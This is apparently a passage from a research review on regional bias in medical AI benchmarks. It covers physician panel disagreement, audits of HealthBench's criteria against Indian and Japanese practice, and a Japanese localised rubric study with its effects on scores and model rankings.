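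Even within one country, two panels' answer keys can disagree about many patients while both identify people at risk. A trade-press summary in Health Imaging's *AIM* describes a study in which two panels set criteria for angiography. The procedure was not done in 57% of the patients whom one panel's criteria classed as appropriate candidates, and in 71.3% of those whom the other's did. Both sets of criteria had some medical validity, since appropriate candidates who did not have angiography had more coronary events than those who did. After adjustment for age, sex and several other factors, their rate was 2.78 times as high by one panel's criteria and 2.47 times as high by the other's.

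Fitch and colleagues report that ratings also vary by specialty, with doctors who perform a procedure rating it highest and primary care doctors rating it lowest. *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001) compared specialty with nationality in a single panel of 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The panel rated 842 indications for bypass surgery and for angioplasty, in which a doctor widens a narrowed artery with a balloon.

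Surgeons rated angioplasty up to 1.22 points lower than cardiologists did, and bypass surgery up to 0.69 points higher. Nationality had no such consistent effect. Spanish members rated angioplasty higher for three of four conditions, but not bypass surgery, and ratings by members from the other countries showed no pattern. This is evidence against a strong national effect in Europe, but the test was weak because there were fewer than three doctors per country on average. Discussion at a joint meeting may also have brought the doctors' ratings closer together. Bernstein and colleagues called the study a pilot and wanted confirmation before multinational panels replaced national ones.

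Practice also varies within a country. Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small area variations in health care delivery*, divided Vermont into 13 areas according to the hospital that residents used most (*The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*), and found wide differences in the use of services among neighbouring communities. A panel drawn from one hospital group may therefore represent its own area better than its country, and a comparison of one American hospital with one British hospital would mix local differences with national ones.

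### Agreement on the list and agreement on patients

American and Swiss panels agreed much more than American and British panels did. In *Appropriateness of upper gastrointestinal endoscopy* (1997), each panel rated about 500 indications for examining the stomach and gullet with a camera. Of the 376 indications that the researchers could compare, 78% fell in the same category for both panels, and 93% showed no major difference. The researchers could not compare the remaining third of the list, so agreement across the whole list could be higher or lower.

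Burnand, Vader and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability of panel-based guidelines for colonoscopy*, compared the panels' ratings of 348 indications for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, and then checked which applied to 577 patients referred for the procedure in Switzerland. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.75 across the list of indications but 0.51 across the patients. The panels disagreed about only a few indications, mostly uncomplicated lower abdominal pain or constipation, but these were among the most common reasons for referral.

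A benchmark that counts every case equally can misstate how often doctors from different countries would agree in practice. Suppose two countries' doctors disagree about 5 of 100 cases, and those 5 describe 30% of the patients in an ordinary clinic. The benchmark would show 95% agreement, but the doctors would agree about only 70% of the clinic's patients. A benchmark can also understate agreement if it contains many rare cases on which the countries differ.

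### The same patient on video

Von dem Knesebeck, Bönte and colleagues (2008), in *Country differences in the diagnosis and management of coronary heart disease*, showed a filmed consultation to 384 primary care doctors, 128 each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Actors played a patient with symptoms of coronary heart disease, all using the same script, and the German doctors saw the American film dubbed into German. The researchers varied the patient's age, sex and social status in the same way in each country, and also varied race in the United States and the United Kingdom. Doctors watched in their own practices and described what they would do for the patient, rather than rating an indication on a scale.

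| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named coronary heart disease as a possible diagnosis | 95% | 88% | 74% |
| Would order a test for it | 89% | 80% | 39% |
| Would prescribe suitable medication before test results | 67% | 48% | 17% |
| Would refer to a cardiologist or specialist facility | 10% | 31% | 19% |
| Days until next appointment (average) | 11.3 | 13.1 | 5.7 |
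| Minutes allotted for a routine consultation (average) | 18 | 10 | 5.5 |

If a rubric gave equal points for naming the disease, ordering a test and prescribing medication, American doctors would average 84%, British doctors 72% and German doctors 43%. German doctors have much less time per visit but want to see the patient again within a week, so they may leave some of this work for the next appointment. A rubric written for a single reply would give them no credit for work left to a later visit.

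The German doctors might still deserve part of their lower score. About a quarter of them did not mention heart disease at all, and that omission is unsafe even in a short appointment. The experiment recorded what doctors would do but did not test which approach was better for patients. Its American doctors came from Massachusetts and its German doctors from North Rhine-Westphalia, and it ran two to four years later in Germany than in the other countries.

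### Physicians grading HealthBench replies

Borgohain and Mariathas provide the most detailed analysis of disagreement among doctors about AI answers. They used a dataset that OpenAI released to check HealthBench's model grader, in which 186 of HealthBench's 262 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgements about whether a reply met a criterion. Each of the 29,511 cases pairs one reply with one criterion, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

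Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in these labels with a simple model:

$$y=\mu+a_{\text{physician}}+b_{\text{criterion}}+e$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the physician says the reply meets the criterion and 0 if not, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $a$ measures how lenient the physician is in general, $b$ how easy the criterion is to meet, and $e$ is the remainder.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
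|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences in physicians' general leniency or strictness explain very little of their disagreement. The average physician marked about 76% of criteria as met. The variance between physicians was 0.0043, which is a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, so a fairly lenient physician would mark about 82% as met and a fairly strict one about 69%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

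The study did not analyse country. It identified physicians only by anonymous codes, and even their specialties were inferred from the cases they had graded. If doctors in one country were more lenient overall, that difference would be part of the 2.4% of variance attributed to physicians, which limits how large it could be. If two countries each supplied half the judgements, their averages could differ by at most about 13 percentage points. If one supplied 90%, the gap could be about 22 points. Without knowing how many judgements came from each country, we can't rule out a substantial national difference in leniency.

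Differences over particular cases could be larger, because they don't have to change any doctor's average. Suppose two American and two Japanese doctors grade whether two replies give the right emergency number, and each doctor assumes that the patient lives in their own country. The Americans pass only the reply that gives 911, and the Japanese pass only the one that gives 119. Each doctor passes one of the two replies, so the physician's share of the variance is zero, although country determines every label. Borgohain and Mariathas's model would include this kind of disagreement in the remainder.

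The 81.8% remainder includes differences between good and bad replies on which the doctors agreed, as well as disagreement, because the model has no term for the quality of each reply. The published figures allow a rough split. Two doctors grading the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no labels the variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11. That is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. This 61% includes any effect of country on how doctors grade the same reply, along with personal judgement, misreadings and inconsistency. No doctor graded the same case twice, so the amount of inconsistency is unknown. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis 53% of the time.

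Another check deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. When the analysis allowed for each physician interpreting each criterion differently, those differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criterion. Physicians therefore seem to differ more in how they apply particular criteria than in how lenient they are overall. National training could be one reason, but so could specialty or temperament.

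The dataset also covers only 34 criteria, each applied to hundreds of cases. Local rules are most likely to appear in HealthBench's tens of thousands of case-specific criteria, such as the one requiring Brazilian emergency numbers. Even if doctors agreed perfectly on the 34, that would show only that they apply shared criteria the same way, but doctors from different countries might still write different criteria.

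Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information explained disagreement between graders better than most of the other factors they tried. HealthBench's physicians had separately labelled some conversations as lacking context or being ambiguously phrased, and graders disagreed in 28.0% of those cases, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. A conversation may not mention the patient's country, and graders from different countries might each assume their own. But the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and they do not distinguish a missing location from a missing age or symptom.

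## Audits of existing benchmarks for regional assumptions

Auditors check the answer key of an existing benchmark to identify whose practice each criterion assumes. An audit costs less than comparing panels of doctors because it requires only the key and some knowledge of another health system. Researchers have audited HealthBench several times because its rubrics are public.

### An Indian chatbot marked against HealthBench

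In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues tried to explain why the sexual-health chatbot Myna Bolo repeatedly scored low in their tests. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health charity in Mumbai, developed the chatbot, which serves women in an underserved community in the city over WhatsApp. It looks up material in a knowledge base before answering and can pass questions to a human expert.

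Dey and colleagues used GPT-4 to find HealthBench's questions on reproductive health and checked the selection by hand, which left 637. They tested Myna Bolo on the 330 that consist of a single message. It answered 244 and gave a "could not respond" message to the other 86. Some of those 86 named places outside its knowledge base, such as Egypt or Germany, and others needed specialist knowledge, such as diagnostic codes. HealthBench's automated grader gave the 244 answers consistently low scores, although local healthcare providers had rated several of them highly. Two native Hindi speakers, one with a background in public health and the other with training in reproductive health, then reviewed the answers to find out why.

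The clearest mismatch is in a question about the cost of an intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive that a clinician places in the womb. The user asked what it costs to have the "t shaped coil" inserted, whether she has to pay herself and what the side effects are. Myna Bolo replied that government hospitals do it free, that private hospitals' fees vary and that a medical store charges about 150 to 300 rupees (a few US dollars), and it listed side effects. The criterion requires the answer to say that insurance often covers IUDs in full as preventive care, and that without insurance the cost can reach $1,300, or occasionally $3,500. These are American arrangements and prices, but the criterion doesn't mention the United States. A woman in Mumbai who received an answer that met the criterion might put off a procedure she could have free at a government hospital.

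Another user asked, "Can I breastfeed in public what are the laws?" Myna Bolo said that India has no specific laws against it and that people generally accept it, and suggested a shawl or dupatta (a long scarf) for privacy. The criterion requires the reply to mention that breastfeeding in public is protected "at least in the US". This wording identifies the rule as American, but a reply must still state it to earn the points.

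According to Dey and colleagues, the rubric also called for an explanation of how the law varies between countries, which they consider irrelevant and possibly confusing for an Indian mother. That is true for Myna Bolo's users, but the question names no country, and a general chatbot that answered everyone with Indian law would mislead most people who asked. Part of the mismatch therefore comes from applying a test of general chatbots to a chatbot whose users are known to live in India.

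A question about the cost of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) shows the same problem more clearly. Myna Bolo quoted 100,000 to 250,000 rupees per cycle. The criterion requires cost estimates and an overview of availability for America, the UK, Europe, Asia and Africa. Its author doesn't seem to have assumed an American patient, but a criterion written to cover every region can still penalise a reply that covers the patient's own region well.

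### Regional misfit and real weakness

A low score on a foreign benchmark can also be deserved. When a user asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo recommended well-cooked, low-mercury fish common in India, such as rohu, katla and pomfret. The paper gives two versions of the rubric's requirement. One lists safe fish, beginning with anchovy, bass and butterfish, which would be of little use to someone shopping in Mumbai. The other lists high-mercury fish to avoid, including shark, swordfish and king mackerel.

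The second requirement is harder to dismiss. The species may come from an American list, but people in coastal India eat shark too, and Myna Bolo named no fish to avoid. A Japanese or Indian doctor could reasonably want the answer to include a warning about which fish to avoid. A localised criterion would keep the requirement and change the names of the fish.

The postpartum depression case mostly shows a real weakness in Myna Bolo's answer. A 28-year-old woman who gave birth two weeks ago writes that she feels depressed, cries every day and can't sleep well. She doesn't know how to find therapy or whether she can see a doctor, and she asks for medicines, perhaps herbal, and home remedies. Myna Bolo told her it was normal to feel this way. It suggested talking to family, meditating, drinking warm turmeric milk and chamomile tea, and seeing a doctor or therapist if the feelings didn't go away.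 It lost points for not naming prescription drugs, such as the antidepressant sertraline or the newer brexanolone and zuranolone.

Dey and colleagues class this as a bias towards American prescriptions, because the drugs are not available in India, "at least without a prescription". But sertraline requires a prescription in the United States too. Their better argument is that a chatbot should not suggest prescription drugs without a consultation, though that applies equally to chatbots in both countries.

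The reply has a more serious fault that the quoted criterion doesn't address. Low mood is common in the first days after a birth and usually lifts within about two weeks. A woman who is still crying every day after two weeks should see a health professional soon, and a careful reply would ask whether she has thought about harming herself or the baby. Deleting the criterion because it reflects American practice would raise the reply's score, even though the reply is also unsafe for a woman in Mumbai.

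The table covers all seven cases in the paper. The judgements in the last column are based on the published replies and criteria, and some differ from the authors' own.

| Question | What the reply lacked, according to the criterion | Likely main cause of the lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an IUD | US insurance cover and dollar prices | Regional misfit |
| Breastfeeding in public | US legal protection | Regional misfit, plus a question that names no country |
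| Cost of IVF | Prices for five regions | A global criterion applied to a local chatbot |
| Fish in pregnancy | Named fish to eat or avoid | Regional list, but also a missing warning |
| Depression after birth | Names of prescription drugs | Mostly a weak reply, and a criterion that misses its main fault |
| Period two weeks late | A pregnancy test "if sexually active" | Literal grading: the reply suggested a test "if there's a chance" |
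| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Advice for a woman aged 48 | Ambiguity: the chatbot read 48 as hours |

Only the first two cases clearly involve American rules in the answer key. In the late-period case, Dey and colleagues defend the softer phrase as more respectful where premarital sex is taboo. That is a cultural point, but the reply had essentially met the criterion. Other audits have found similar faults. About a third of the 67 items flagged during the review of *JHealthBench-L* were flagged because of defects in HealthBench's own criteria, such as duplicates and contradictions, which would be defects in any country.

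A local chatbot also loses points for short answers, because many criteria call for details of symptoms, prevalence, treatment, helplines and insurance. The charity's research with its users, some of whom have limited literacy, found that they want brief next steps and warning signs. That preference may be just as common among patients in Chicago.

The study does not estimate how often regional misfit occurs. Its abstract uses the word "many" without a figure, and the paper reports neither an average score nor how many of the 244 answers lost points unfairly. The two reviewers are co-authors, two other authors work at the foundation that runs the chatbot, and the foundation's public health staff checked the themes. These people know the users best, but they also have reasons to find fault with the test. The reviewers looked for unfair penalties because they were trying to explain low scores,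 and nobody checked the high-scoring answers for points that an Indian doctor would have withheld.

### Sorting a whole benchmark by fit with Japan

Hisada and colleagues covered all 5,000 HealthBench cases, so their audit has figures that the Indian one lacks. They used Gemini to sort the cases into three categories. "Directly applicable" cases needed little or no change. "Applicable with adjustments" cases were sound in principle, but details such as hotline numbers or disease frequency needed changing. "Inapplicable" cases conflicted with Japanese law, guidelines or institutions and needed a complete redesign.

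| Verdict | Conversations | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable | 4,106 (82.1%) | 1,956 (39.1%) |
| Applicable with adjustments | 716 (14.3%) | 2,855 (57.1%) |
| Inapplicable | 133 (2.7%) | 189 (3.8%) |

The conversation counts add up to 4,955, so 45 conversations have no verdict in the table. Most of the rubrics that did not fit are in the middle row, and only 3.8% of all rubrics could not be adjusted.

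One of the paper's examples shows why the lack of a check by Japanese doctors matters. A user with scalp psoriasis can't afford to return to the clinic. The criterion asks whether the reply distinguishes short unsupervised use of clobetasol, a very strong steroid, from longer supervised use. Gemini judged the criterion inapplicable because clobetasol is prescription-only in Japan, and Hisada and colleagues present it as rewarding advice that is dangerous there. Clobetasol is also prescription-only in the United States. The advice may still be unwise in Japan, but the reason given doesn't distinguish the two countries, just as it didn't with sertraline. An auditor who knows only one health system can easily mistake a rule that other countries share for a local one.

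Hisada and colleagues also translated the conversations into Japanese, had GPT-4.1 answer them and graded the replies against the original English rubrics. GPT-4.1 scored 0.446, compared with the 0.479 OpenAI reported for the original. The drop was largest in the global health theme, from 0.398 to 0.338, where regional differences might be expected to matter most. But the score for following instructions fell from 0.631 to 0.395, much further than the score for accuracy, which fell from 0.604 to 0.536. This suggests that translation and wording account for a good part of the loss. Each reply was also graded only once.

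A drop of 3.3 points is small if three-fifths of the rubrics don't suit Japan. Perhaps each rubric contains only one or two regional details, or perhaps GPT-4.1 still gave American advice in Japanese and earned points for it. The results fit either explanation, because the study changed the language of the conversations but not the answer key.

LLM-jp-3.1, an open-source model built in Japan, did far worse, averaging −0.062 because its deductions outweighed the points it earned. Hisada and colleagues do not attribute this score to Japanese medical practice. When a user with sickle cell anaemia who couldn't see a doctor immediately asked about painkillers, the model named two common drugs but gave no doses and no danger signs such as chest pain or fever, information that a patient needs as much in Japan as in the United States.

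### Expert opinion and the guidelines behind it

The audits so far looked for criteria that don't fit a particular country. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench's criteria are based on expert opinion, which evidence-based medicine ranks below systematic reviews of trials. They argue that such a benchmark risks turning regional bias and individual doctors' quirks into a standard. Automated grading may add its own biases. They expect these problems to be worst in low- and middle-income countries, because HealthBench has few cases on neglected tropical diseases and its criteria often don't match local guidelines.

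They would tie each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and weight it by the strength of the evidence, using GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Their plan also includes "contextual override logic", which would presumably let local circumstances take precedence over a general criterion. They intend the rubrics for training as well as testing, since developers can use rubric scores as the reward when training a model.

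*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a review of who has the means to test AI systems, classes the Kenyan team's critique of HealthBench as a proposal only. The team compared HealthBench's published documentation with Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines, but ran no evaluation and had no access to models or computing power. The critique therefore gives reasons to expect mismatches, but does not measure how many there are or how they affect scores.

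*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) supports part of the complaint about diseases. It examined 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks and found 39 about malaria and 25 about tuberculosis, compared with 365 about COVID-19. Malaria and tuberculosis together kill more than 1.8 million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. Neither is on the World Health Organization's list of neglected tropical diseases, so the count is only indirect evidence of how well benchmarks cover the diseases on that list. The count also doesn't assess answer keys, which could assume drugs and tests found only in rich hospitals even in a benchmark with hundreds of malaria cases.

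Guidelines may also be a less settled standard than the proposal suggests. *Beyond the Benchmark*, a blog post by Qhala, the organisation behind the critique, argues for African benchmarks partly by citing a study that found more than 90 different clinical guidelines in use in Kenya. Someone would have to choose among them before tying a criterion to a single Kenyan guideline.

Kaul and Khurshid tested how far the expert-written criteria in HealthBench Professional depart from guidelines. They had the model Gemini 3 Flash Preview sort the benchmark's 1,135 criteria and look for a passage supporting each clinical one, and they checked its work by hand. They set aside 150 criteria as non-clinical, leaving 985.

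| Result for the clinical criteria | Number | Share of 985 |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in a guideline or similar document supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The guideline contains nothing on the point | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | 0.9% |

Kaul and Khurshid estimate that guidelines support 86% of the criteria, allowing for errors of up to 3%. In large studies of real care, doctors followed guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time. Physicians who write criteria therefore seem to stay closer to guidelines than physicians who treat patients. This weakens the charge that expert-written rubrics mostly record personal opinion, although the 86% figure comes from a later benchmark than the one Mutisya and colleagues criticised.

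The audit is much weaker evidence against regional bias. The published tally sorts criteria by level of support but does not show which countries' guidelines the passages came from. A criterion passes if a guideline supports it, but to be free of regional bias it would have to agree with the guidelines of every country where people use the benchmark. For example, a criterion based on the American definition of hypertension would count as fully supported, although the main European guidelines contradict it. Any number of the 881 criteria could have this problem. Another country's guideline could also support some of the 28 contradicted criteria.

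This kind of audit is also likely to miss the most obvious regional mismatches. Clinical guidelines seldom contain prices, breastfeeding laws or crisis hotline numbers, so a criterion about one of these would probably be among the 67 with no matching text or the 150 non-clinical ones. The non-clinical group includes criteria about seeking context, so it could include one that rewards asking where the patient lives.

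Someone could turn the audit into a test for regional bias by checking each of the 985 criteria against guidelines from, for example, the United States, Japan, India and Kenya, and counting how many are supported in all four. They would have to separate criteria that a country's guidelines contradict from those the guidelines don't address, because otherwise a country with few published guidelines would appear to reject most of the benchmark.

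### Checklists that do not ask about country

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks on MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria. A language model used each benchmark's public documents to propose a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each criterion, and three language-technology researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected the scores. The researchers found that 37 benchmarks (66%) were insufficiently diverse or representative, and that 31 (55%) had no clear data audit or expert review.

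MedCheck assesses whether a benchmark's data represent "the target population" and whether its developers set goals for diversity and backed them with numbers. The 66% is therefore not an estimate of how many benchmarks are regionally biased. A test made for American hospitals could score well on both criteria, while an international one could score badly because it includes too few children. Chen and colleagues relied on public documents, so a benchmark with a varied but undescribed set of cases would also score poorly.

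None of the checklist's 23 questions on design and data mentions country or health system. Two of them cover whether qualified medical experts took part and whether the benchmark relies on recognised medical sources, such as clinical guidelines. A benchmark built entirely by cardiologists from Boston using American guidelines would satisfy both.

MedCheck also assesses whether benchmarks align with international standards such as the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and half had no alignment. These standards give diseases shared names and codes, which helps hospitals exchange records, but they don't specify how to treat patients.

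*InclusionMed* comes closer to such an audit, because its reviewers consider region, among other things, when they judge what a candidate benchmark would add to their collection. They dropped HealthBench because it did not separate the models well enough, however, not because of region. Zheng and colleagues are more specific about region. They compare HealthBench with their own Chinese benchmark and describe HealthBench as globally framed, with no coverage of guidelines specific to China.

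### From misfitting criteria to lost points

The IUD criterion alone shows that HealthBench contains American assumptions, but not how much they affect a model's score. In the formula given earlier, $d\,(p-r)$, an audit of the criteria can at best estimate $d$, the share of points that depend on region. It does not show how often a model gives each country's answer ($p$ and $r$).

If $d$ is about 6%, as estimated earlier from Hisada and colleagues' counts, a model that gives the American answer to 90% of the criteria on which the two keys differ, and the Japanese answer to 10%, would score about 4.8 points higher under the American key than under the Japanese one. A model that gives each answer half the time would score the same under both, although an audit would find the same foreign criteria in the rubrics. Myna Bolo, built for one city, is close to the extreme case, so its losses don't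 reliably indicate what a general model would lose. Finding $p$ and $r$ for a general model requires marking its actual replies once against each country's key.

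## The same answers marked under translated and localised rubrics

Researchers in Japan marked the same model replies against two answer keys, one a plain machine translation of HealthBench's criteria and the other a localised version. *JHealthBench-L*, published in November 2026, rebuilt 79 HealthBench cases for Japanese patients and scored 18 AI models on them. It comes from Ubie, a health technology company, and the Nara group that audited HealthBench (Hisada and colleagues). In 44 of the 79 cases the conversation stayed the same, so the grader could mark identical replies under both keys.

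### Building the Japanese key

GPT-5.5 first translated the conversations and criteria into Japanese without changing any medical content, which produced the translated key. It also estimated how much work each case would need to suit Japan. The team left out cases meant for clinicians and drew 300 candidates, 20 from each of 15 specialties. GPT-5.5 estimated that 270 of them needed changes. The physicians worked on 80 cases from this pool, so the results can't show how much of HealthBench fails to fit Japan. The team later dropped one case because it asked for a translation from English into French.

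GPT-5.5 then searched the web and drafted a Japanese version of each case, citing government agencies, medical societies and package inserts. It labelled each criterion as translated, edited (a Japanese name or number replaces a foreign one) or adapted (the original premise doesn't hold in Japan). In a pilot case about cough syrup, the Japanese syrup has different ingredients, so a criterion with only the brand name changed would have deducted points for an accurate statement about them.

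Next, one of five specialists compared the original, the translation and the draft, then chose one version of each criterion or rewrote it. Two physicians who had not worked on the case reviewed the result without knowing where each wording came from. A final group, centred on the physician co-authors, settled any objections.

| Specialist's decision | Criteria | Share of 1,030 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's draft | 831 | 80.7% |
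| Kept the plain translation | 149 | 14.5% |
| Rewrote the criterion | 45 | 4.4% |
| Deleted the criterion | 5 | 0.5% |

The 80.7% overstates how much localising the model did, because GPT-5.5 had labelled 364 of the 831 adopted drafts as translation only. On the other 467 criteria, or 45% of all criteria, a specialist accepted a real change from the model. The specialists accepted nearly nine in ten such changes, although they saw the draft before deciding and may have leaned towards it. The team budgeted one hour of physician time per case and paid about 860,000 yen in all.

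Reviewers asked for changes to 14.1% of the criteria that had kept the plain translation, compared with 5.0% of the adopted drafts. The five leftover foreign assumptions looked Japanese on the surface. In one, the draft had inserted the name of a Japanese institution, but the service that the criterion describes does not exist in Japan. A search for foreign names would miss this kind of error. Others kept the foreign institution beside the Japanese one, or used a foreign convention for classifying drugs.

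The paper also concludes that pruning criteria and changing their points requires a physician, because the model mostly added detail. The model's edited and adapted drafts were typically 15% longer than the translation. But its instructions forbade it to delete, merge or split criteria or to change points, so the study did not test whether it could make those changes.

The two reviewers' 93.7% agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly every verdict was "no issue", so they would have agreed about as often by chance, and kappa was close to zero.

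### Effects on scores and verdicts

The 18 models are five commercial models, five general open models, seven with extra training in Japanese and one with extra medical training. Each wrote three replies to every conversation, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B graded them. The average score rose by 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.049), from 0.424 under the translated rubric to 0.451 under the localised one. In the 44 cases with identical replies, the rise was 0.018, and its confidence interval includes zero.

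Individual verdicts changed much more. Some of that change is noise, because the grader doesn't always give the same verdict twice. On 183 criteria with the same text and points in both keys, the grader reached a different verdict on the same reply 7.3% of the time.

To estimate how many verdicts changed because of the new text, let $n$ be the noise rate, $f$ the share of verdicts that differed and $c$ the share that would differ with a perfectly consistent grader. If noise is equally common whether or not the text changed,

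$$f=c\,(1-n)+(1-c)\,n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{f-n}{1-2n}.$$

| Criteria, on identical replies | Verdicts that differed ($f$) | Estimated effect of the new text ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| Same text in both keys | 7.3% | 0% |
| Translated again in other words | 10.7% | 4% |
| All criteria with modified text | 17.7% | 12% |
| Adapted because the premise fails in Japan | 25.5% | 21% |
| Changed during the final reviews | 28.3% | 25% |

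A noise rate of 7.3% is not unusual. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge two chatbot benchmarks ten times with its randomness setting at zero, and about 5% of its verdicts still flipped between runs. Qwen3.8-27B ran with that setting at 0.7, so the Japanese team could probably have reduced the noise.

The localised key also corrects faults unrelated to Japan. For example, a user asks whether an unknown herbal mix definitely cures migraines, and the original criterion gives 10 points for "incorrectly" stating that it can't, although that statement is right in any country. The team used two other models to sort the 772 modified criteria by the reason for the change. Every run classed the same 335 as adaptations to Japan, 231 as changes of wording and 58 as general improvements. The classification of the remaining 148 varied between runs. The 17.7% therefore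 measures the effect of all the rewriting, and the 25.5% is the better guide to localisation.

On the negative criteria adapted to Japan, which deduct points for mistakes, the grader found the mistake 7.1 percentage points less often under the localised key than under the translated one. The researchers count these as false penalties under the translated key, and the chest-pain case suggests that many were. However, the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 11.7 points, and the difference may also reflect the longer localised drafts, since a negative criterion with more conditions is harder to trigger in any country.

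These results also allow a rough check of the earlier formula for the effect of a change of key, $d\,(p-r)$. About a third of the localised criteria (335 of 1,022) are Japan-specific, and on those the models averaged 0.381 under the translated key and 0.420 under the localised one. A third of that difference is about 0.013, half of the total rise of 0.027. Repairs and changes to the other 35 conversations could account for the rest.

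Results varied widely between models. On the Japan-specific criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 0.15 higher under the localised key than under the translated one, while the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.05 lower. A version of Qwen3-8B with further training on Japanese text scored 0.17 higher than the original on these criteria, compared with 0.11 higher overall. This is some evidence that the localised criteria measure knowledge of Japan.

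### One reply about chest pain

In the translated version of the Brazilian chest-pain case, the user writes in Japanese, but the 9-point criterion still requires the Brazilian emergency numbers.

Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive, and mentioned the #7119 advice line. Its reply scored 0.51 under the translated key and 0.84 under the localised one. The grader's verdict changed on only 4 of the 25 criteria, including the one about the ambulance. Under the translated key, the reply also lost points for not telling the patient to take aspirin.

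None of the 54 replies from the 18 models met the ambulance criterion under the translated key, and 48 met it under the localised one. The other six advised calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department but didn't give the number. Most adults in Japan know to dial 119, so the localised criterion may also be too literal, and it is debatable whether those six replies should have lost 9 points.

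The researchers chose this case as their example because one kind of change explains several of its flipped verdicts, so it is far from typical. Its score rose by 0.33, compared with an average of 0.018 for the 44 cases with identical replies.

### Why the ranking mostly held

Every model lost 9 points on the ambulance criterion in every reply, so that criterion could not change their ranking. Other errors partly cancelled out within a case, because a reply could gain on one rewritten criterion and lose on another. The models' scores were also far apart, ranging from 0.285 to 0.627 under the localised key.

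Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by comparing every pair of models. It is 1 if all pairs keep their order and −1 if all reverse. Eighteen models form 153 pairs. Between the two keys, 139 kept their order and 14 reversed:

$$\tau=\frac{139-14}{153}=0.817$$

The published scores show that the two models in each of the 14 reversed pairs were within 4.1 points of each other (on a scale of 100) under the translated key. About a third of the 43 pairs with gaps that small reversed, and none of the other 110 did. The translated key is therefore good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but a poor way to choose between two similar ones.

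One of the reversals was near the top. Weblab-MedLLM, which its developers trained further on Japanese medical papers, textbooks and guidelines, was 2.0 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol under the translated key and 6.4 points behind under the localised one. Weblab-MedLLM's score hardly changed under the localised key, despite its Japanese medical training, while GPT-6.1-Sol's rose by 7.7 points. A change of this size is several times the gap between the leading models on HealthBench Professional at its launch.

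*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a study of general chatbots, found the same contrast between stable rankings and unstable verdicts. It compared how crowdworkers and experts had judged the same pairs of replies. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time, but both ranked the six models in the same order. Jha then calculated how likely switching groups would be to change the ranking if more models were spread over the same range of scores.

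| Models ranked | Gap between neighbours | Chance that the order changes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | over 99.9% |

A stable ranking may therefore reflect how few models a study includes and how far apart their scores are, and is weak evidence of the key's quality. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar pattern in image recognition. Accepting correct labels that the original key had left out raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the rankings before and after agreed closely, with a tau of 0.90.

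Rankings can also agree because strong models do well on almost any test. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ran 29 models on a translated general-knowledge test and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Tau between the translated ranking and the ranking on a Swedish set of university entrance and professional licensing questions, including some for physicians, was 0.89. It fell to 0.51 for facts about Sweden. For those facts, the translated score added no significant information beyond the model's size and its skill in Swedish. That test was the only one with open-ended answers, so the format may explain part of the drop.

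The 0.817 for Japan comes from comparing two versions of the same cases, and many of their criteria are identical or differ only in wording. A Japanese benchmark written from scratch would probably agree less with the translated one, and it might also be closer to what local users want. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found that a general test written in Chinese correlated at 0.68 with human judgements of models in Chinese, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of an English test.

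### When individual verdicts matter

A hospital that sets a pass mark can tolerate fewer wrong verdicts than someone who only wants to know which models are broadly competent. With a pass mark of 0.50, the hospital would reject GPT-6.1-Sol under the translated rubric, where the model scored 0.497, and accept it under the localised one, where it scored 0.574, regardless of how it ranked against other models.

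Developers also read individual verdicts to see what a model gets wrong. From the translated chest-pain results, they might conclude that all 18 models fail to tell patients with chest pain to call an ambulance, and spend time fixing a problem the models don't have.

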